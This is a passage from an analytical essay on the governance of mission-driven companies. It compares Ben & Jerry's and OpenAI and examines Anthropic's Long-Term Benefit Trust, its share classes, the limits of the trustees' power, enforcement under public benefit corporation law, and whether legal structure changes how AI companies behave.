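The argument about incentives is convincing because the Ben and Jerry's directors bore almost none of the cost when pension funds sold Unilever securities over a decision about one ice cream brand. A board that picks its own members can also change in ways its founders did not expect. The first independent directors came from the old company's board, and few people in 2000 would have predicted a fight with Unilever over the West Bank. Fried and Reiter expect the risk at OpenAI to grow over time for the same reason.

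The evidence of harm to investors is weaker. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever had just published disappointing results, and a news report they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also note that Unilever's chief executive left, although another report they cite links this to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. The divestments and lawsuits are better evidence, but they total far less than $10 billion. OpenAI's investors were in real danger of losing everything in 2023, but the share sale planned before the crisis still went ahead.

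On the mission, Fried and Reiter argue that Zinger's licence was due to expire and he now has permanent rights, the opposite of what the board wanted. That is true, but Zinger got those rights because Unilever overruled the board. A board that could override its owner would have ended the sales. The directors can be blamed for misjudging how Unilever would respond, but the outcome seems to reflect the board's lack of power at least as much as its overreach.

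It also depends on what the board was trying to achieve. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. Cohen seems to see the mission that way. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, Wells-Spackman (2026) reports him saying that the current fight was about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". The board also won promises of about $25 million for causes it supported. Fried and Reiter count this money as a cost the directors imposed on Unilever, but the directors could see it as progress on their mission.

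OpenAI fits the theory less well. Fried and Reiter treat Sam Altman's dismissal as at least partly about safety, but the law firm that reviewed it blamed a breakdown of trust. If the firm was right, the directors did something any board might do, and did it badly. Directors chosen by investors might have prepared better, but they could have reached the same decision.

Two cases are also a very small sample. Even if only half of all such boards ended in a public crisis, two picked at random would both do so a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two examples and don't claim that every such board will fail. The count leaves out the twenty years in which the Ben and Jerry's board worked without open conflict and may have saved a factory.

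Their preferred safeguard is to let a large majority of investors dismiss the mission's guardians, as Anthropic does. That could restrain a reckless board in a company with many shareholders, some of whom might care about the mission. But Ben and Jerry's had only one shareholder, Unilever, which could have used the same safeguard to dismiss the board whenever it liked. The promise that helped Unilever win the company in 2000 would then have meant very little.

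## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: a mission body without a charity

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has no parent charity, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its directors. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which grows richer when OpenAI's shares rise, the trust has no claim on profits.

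Anthropic changed its voting rules shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special voting shares for its founders. On the day of the listing, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asked who could say no when commercial pressure and the mission conflict.

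### From one director to a majority

The trust acts through Class T stock, which only it holds. Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the stock would elect one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three. The increases depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

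The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, as the directors of many charities do. In July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported another appointment in October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October.

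| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell is a former White House official, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, so for about five months the trust's directors could not outvote the other three. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

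The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat, but they left it empty while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. They may have been content with how the board was working, or slow to find a candidate. Either way, a board majority is worth less if its holder doesn't use it.

### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to register the share offering, sets out what each class of stock can do.

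| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters and in the election of the other directors | None |
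| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's Class N stock is almost the opposite of OpenAI's Class N stock, which carries the right to appoint directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, kept the same division of power.

The founders' single Class F share lets them elect the three directors whom the trust does not. All the other voting shares together carry 49.9% of the vote, so investors can't win a general vote against the founders even if they all agree. The founders' power also doesn't depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and would keep the vote if they did. They lose it once fewer than three of them have remained in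 the holding company for 90 days.

After that, the board would divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. Companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a bidder cannot replace the whole board at one meeting.

Class T stock gives the trust no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. To stop a merger, for example, the trustees must rely on the directors they elected to block it before the founders and investors vote. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can directly refuse its consent to a sale. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That is true in the sense that four directors can outvote three, but the filing's summary of Class T stock lists no separate veto.

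### Who can overrule the trustees?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the trust's early years, quotes Anthropic and lawyers familiar with the design as saying that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large a majority it required.

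The company's charter did not contain this power. The version loops read, which was in force before the listing, allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed and several classes of shareholders approved by a supermajority. loops therefore inferred that any way of overriding the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

The offering documents suggest a different balance of power. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which gives employees only votes on a few matters.

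The filing's summary of voting rights includes no power for investors to override the trust on their own. If the old supermajority rule survives and counts votes, investors can't use it without the founders, who hold more than half the votes. If it counts shares, investors might be able to use it alone. Either way, the coalition that Mowshowitz describes matters more, because its members work together every day.

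That coalition resembles the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Altman and the staff had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave, and a mass departure would have hurt them as well as the board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could challenge the trustees by voting, without resigning. Trustees who wanted to remove Dario Amodei could still legally elect directors who would do it, but they would have to expect the other side to vote to change the trust, which makes their threat less credible.

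Giving employees this role has some advantages. They know far more about the models than part-time trustees do, and many presumably joined because of the mission. They might also stop trustees who had lost sight of it, which is the danger Fried and Reiter see in boards that answer to nobody. But employees usually hold shares too, so their vote would protect the mission best in disputes where they would not lose money by protecting it.

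The founders' interests are also mixed. Their filing describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of the mission, and their pledges reduce what they gain from a higher share price, but they also run the company that the trust is supposed to check. As long as the founders hold Class F stock, the trustees are better placed to resist outside investors than to resist the founders.

### What the trustees know and what they have done

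The trust's best-documented information right is advance notice of a few major events. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of most of the company's shares. This notice might let the directors chosen by the trustees block a sale in time. The trustees would not learn from it that a safety test had gone badly or that managers had decided to release a model early.

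The trustees could learn more from the directors they elected. Liddell and Narasimhan, both elected by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee. This looks like a better channel than the OpenAI board had in 2022. But directors owe their duties to Anthropic, and it is unclear how much confidential information they may share with the trustees. The committee also depends on Anthropic's staff for technical facts, unless it hires outside experts.

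No public evidence shows that the trustees have their own staff. Without staff, five people with other careers would have to judge a company whose products change every few months. According to the filing, the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Mowshowitz thinks it still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke's appointment fits Mowshowitz's view, since an economist can judge how AI might affect jobs much better than whether a model is concealing its abilities.

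Anthropic describes the trustees' work as choosing directors and giving advice. When it announced the appointment of another trustee, it said the trust advises the board and leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Advice can change a company's decisions, but outsiders can rarely see whether it has.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the trustees one public outlet. It assesses the company against five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Trustees who thought the company was neglecting its mission could say so there, and investors and journalists would notice. Anthropic has also published its assessment, while OpenAI Group seems to have missed the deadline for its own. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and the trustees cannot change the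 company's decisions by commenting on it.

The trustees have clearly used their power to choose directors and new trustees. They are not publicly known to have caused Anthropic to delay a model, change a safety rule or turn down a contract. They may have influenced such decisions in private, but no testimony like Zico Kolter's has revealed it. For now, the case for the trust's real influence rests on what it could do, without the record of past actions that partly supports the case for the OpenAI committee's influence.

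### Pressure from people without votes

According to Lichtenberg, the trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic says they hold no equity. A trustee who objected to a profitable release would therefore lose no money, unlike the OpenAI directors whose own companies do business with OpenAI.

Anthropic has less freedom than the trustees who supervise it. Mowshowitz says it has $131 billion in cash, out of $141 billion raised, which should make it easier to refuse money from a customer or investor. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, six times its cash, and Anthropic will need years of rapidly growing revenue to meet them. A trustee who asked for a long pause would have to explain how the company could pay its suppliers in the meantime.

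*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, the Harvard Law Review publication that includes the chapter on amoral drift, suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. Anthropic's stock structure is open to this criticism. The trust and the founders can both resist a hostile shareholder, but Class T and Class F stock gives them no power to make a supplier deliver chips or an engineer stay.

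To protect the company's mission, the trust elects most of Anthropic's board independently of its managers. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having a fully independent committee for nominations and governance. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, which weakened an ordinary check on management.

### Who can enforce the mission?

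Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. California and Delaware can still enforce ordinary laws against it, but they cannot use charity law to demand safety commitments as they did with OpenAI. If the trustees neglect their job, no public official is specifically responsible for making them do it.

Anthropic has also kept its giving outside charity law. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a wholly owned company rather than a tax-exempt charity so that it can choose among different forms of giving. Anthropic therefore owns the fund that is supposed to carry out its commitment. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, 5% would be worth $75 billion.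 The board may add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

Delaware's PBC law therefore matters more at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors have to balance profit and public benefit on every subject, whereas OpenAI Group's directors have to put the mission first on safety and security, as Not For Private Gain notes. Only shareholders can sue over the balance. The listing made this much easier by lowering the stake they need from 2% of the shares, worth $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, to $2 million worth.

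The lower threshold lets pension funds and wealthy individuals who care about AI safety sue, but they would have little chance of winning if courts defer to directors as the Delaware court did in the MPower case. Most shareholders who sue will also care more about their returns than about humanity. The trust probably can't sue under this rule, because it has a single share with no economic value. The Effective Altruism Forum post quotes the lawyers as saying that the company and long-standing groups of large shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, so enforcement would fall mostly to the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

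PBC law is better at defending a board that wants to protect the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but his price was so high that refusing it could have breached their duties, whereas a PBC's directors may refuse such an offer. Under Anthropic's filing, the public benefit rules would still bind directors if Class T stock ended up with someone not committed to the mission. The rules allow directors to be careful but don't require it, and the company has wide leeway in judging its own success. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the same reporter that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

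### Does corporate structure change conduct?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute published on the day Anthropic listed, examines whether the legal structures of leading AI companies affect what they do. It compares the structures and practices of OpenAI and Anthropic with those of Google, an ordinary for-profit company that describes its AI mission in similar terms. If structure has a strong effect, the companies should behave differently when their missions conflict with profit, and OpenAI's behavior should have changed as its structure did.

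Lévesque concludes that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve such conflicts in favour of financial interest. The proposed explanation is that training and running AI models takes so much money that every company must keep investors willing to provide it, regardless of its charter. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

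Google is the most useful part of the comparison because it shows how an AI company behaves without a mission body. If Anthropic and OpenAI behave much like Google in public, their structures have at least not produced a difference that is easy to see. The finding also fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the nonprofit board had complete legal control but could not prevent the chief executive it had dismissed from returning.

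With only three companies, the study can't separate the effects of structure from those of other differences, such as founders, customers and funding. OpenAI's changes over time help a little, because much of the company stayed the same, but its size and competitors changed along with its legal form. Anthropic's trust elected only a minority of directors in its early years, so conduct from that period is weak evidence of what a trust-elected majority would do.

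Counting which side won each conflict may also hide differences of degree. Suppose two companies both release a profitable model, but one spends two extra months testing it. Profit prevailed in both cases, but the extra testing may have prevented serious harm. The count also leaves out plans that managers dropped because they expected the board to reject them. And a company that believes it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer may regard revenue as part of its mission. Its commercial choices are then harder to count as defeats for the mission, even though the belief is convenient for the company.

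Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* takes the opposite view, arguing that OpenAI's restructuring gave the company more freedom to pursue profit because the charity's main work used to be governing the business and now resembles that of European foundations that own companies and give money away. On this view, structure affects how hard a company competes, even if all of them compete. The argument rests on as few companies as Lévesque's does, and a standoff with one customer could have resulted more from Anthropic's leaders than from its trust.

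The evidence counts against the claim that a special legal form alone can make an AI company put its mission before profit. It does not rule out smaller effects on testing, timing or the choice of customers. Finding them would require board minutes and a list of decisions in which caution cost substantial money, with the positions that directors, managers and trustees took on each. Anthropic could supply much of this without revealing technical information, and the trustees' annual commentary would be an obvious place to start.
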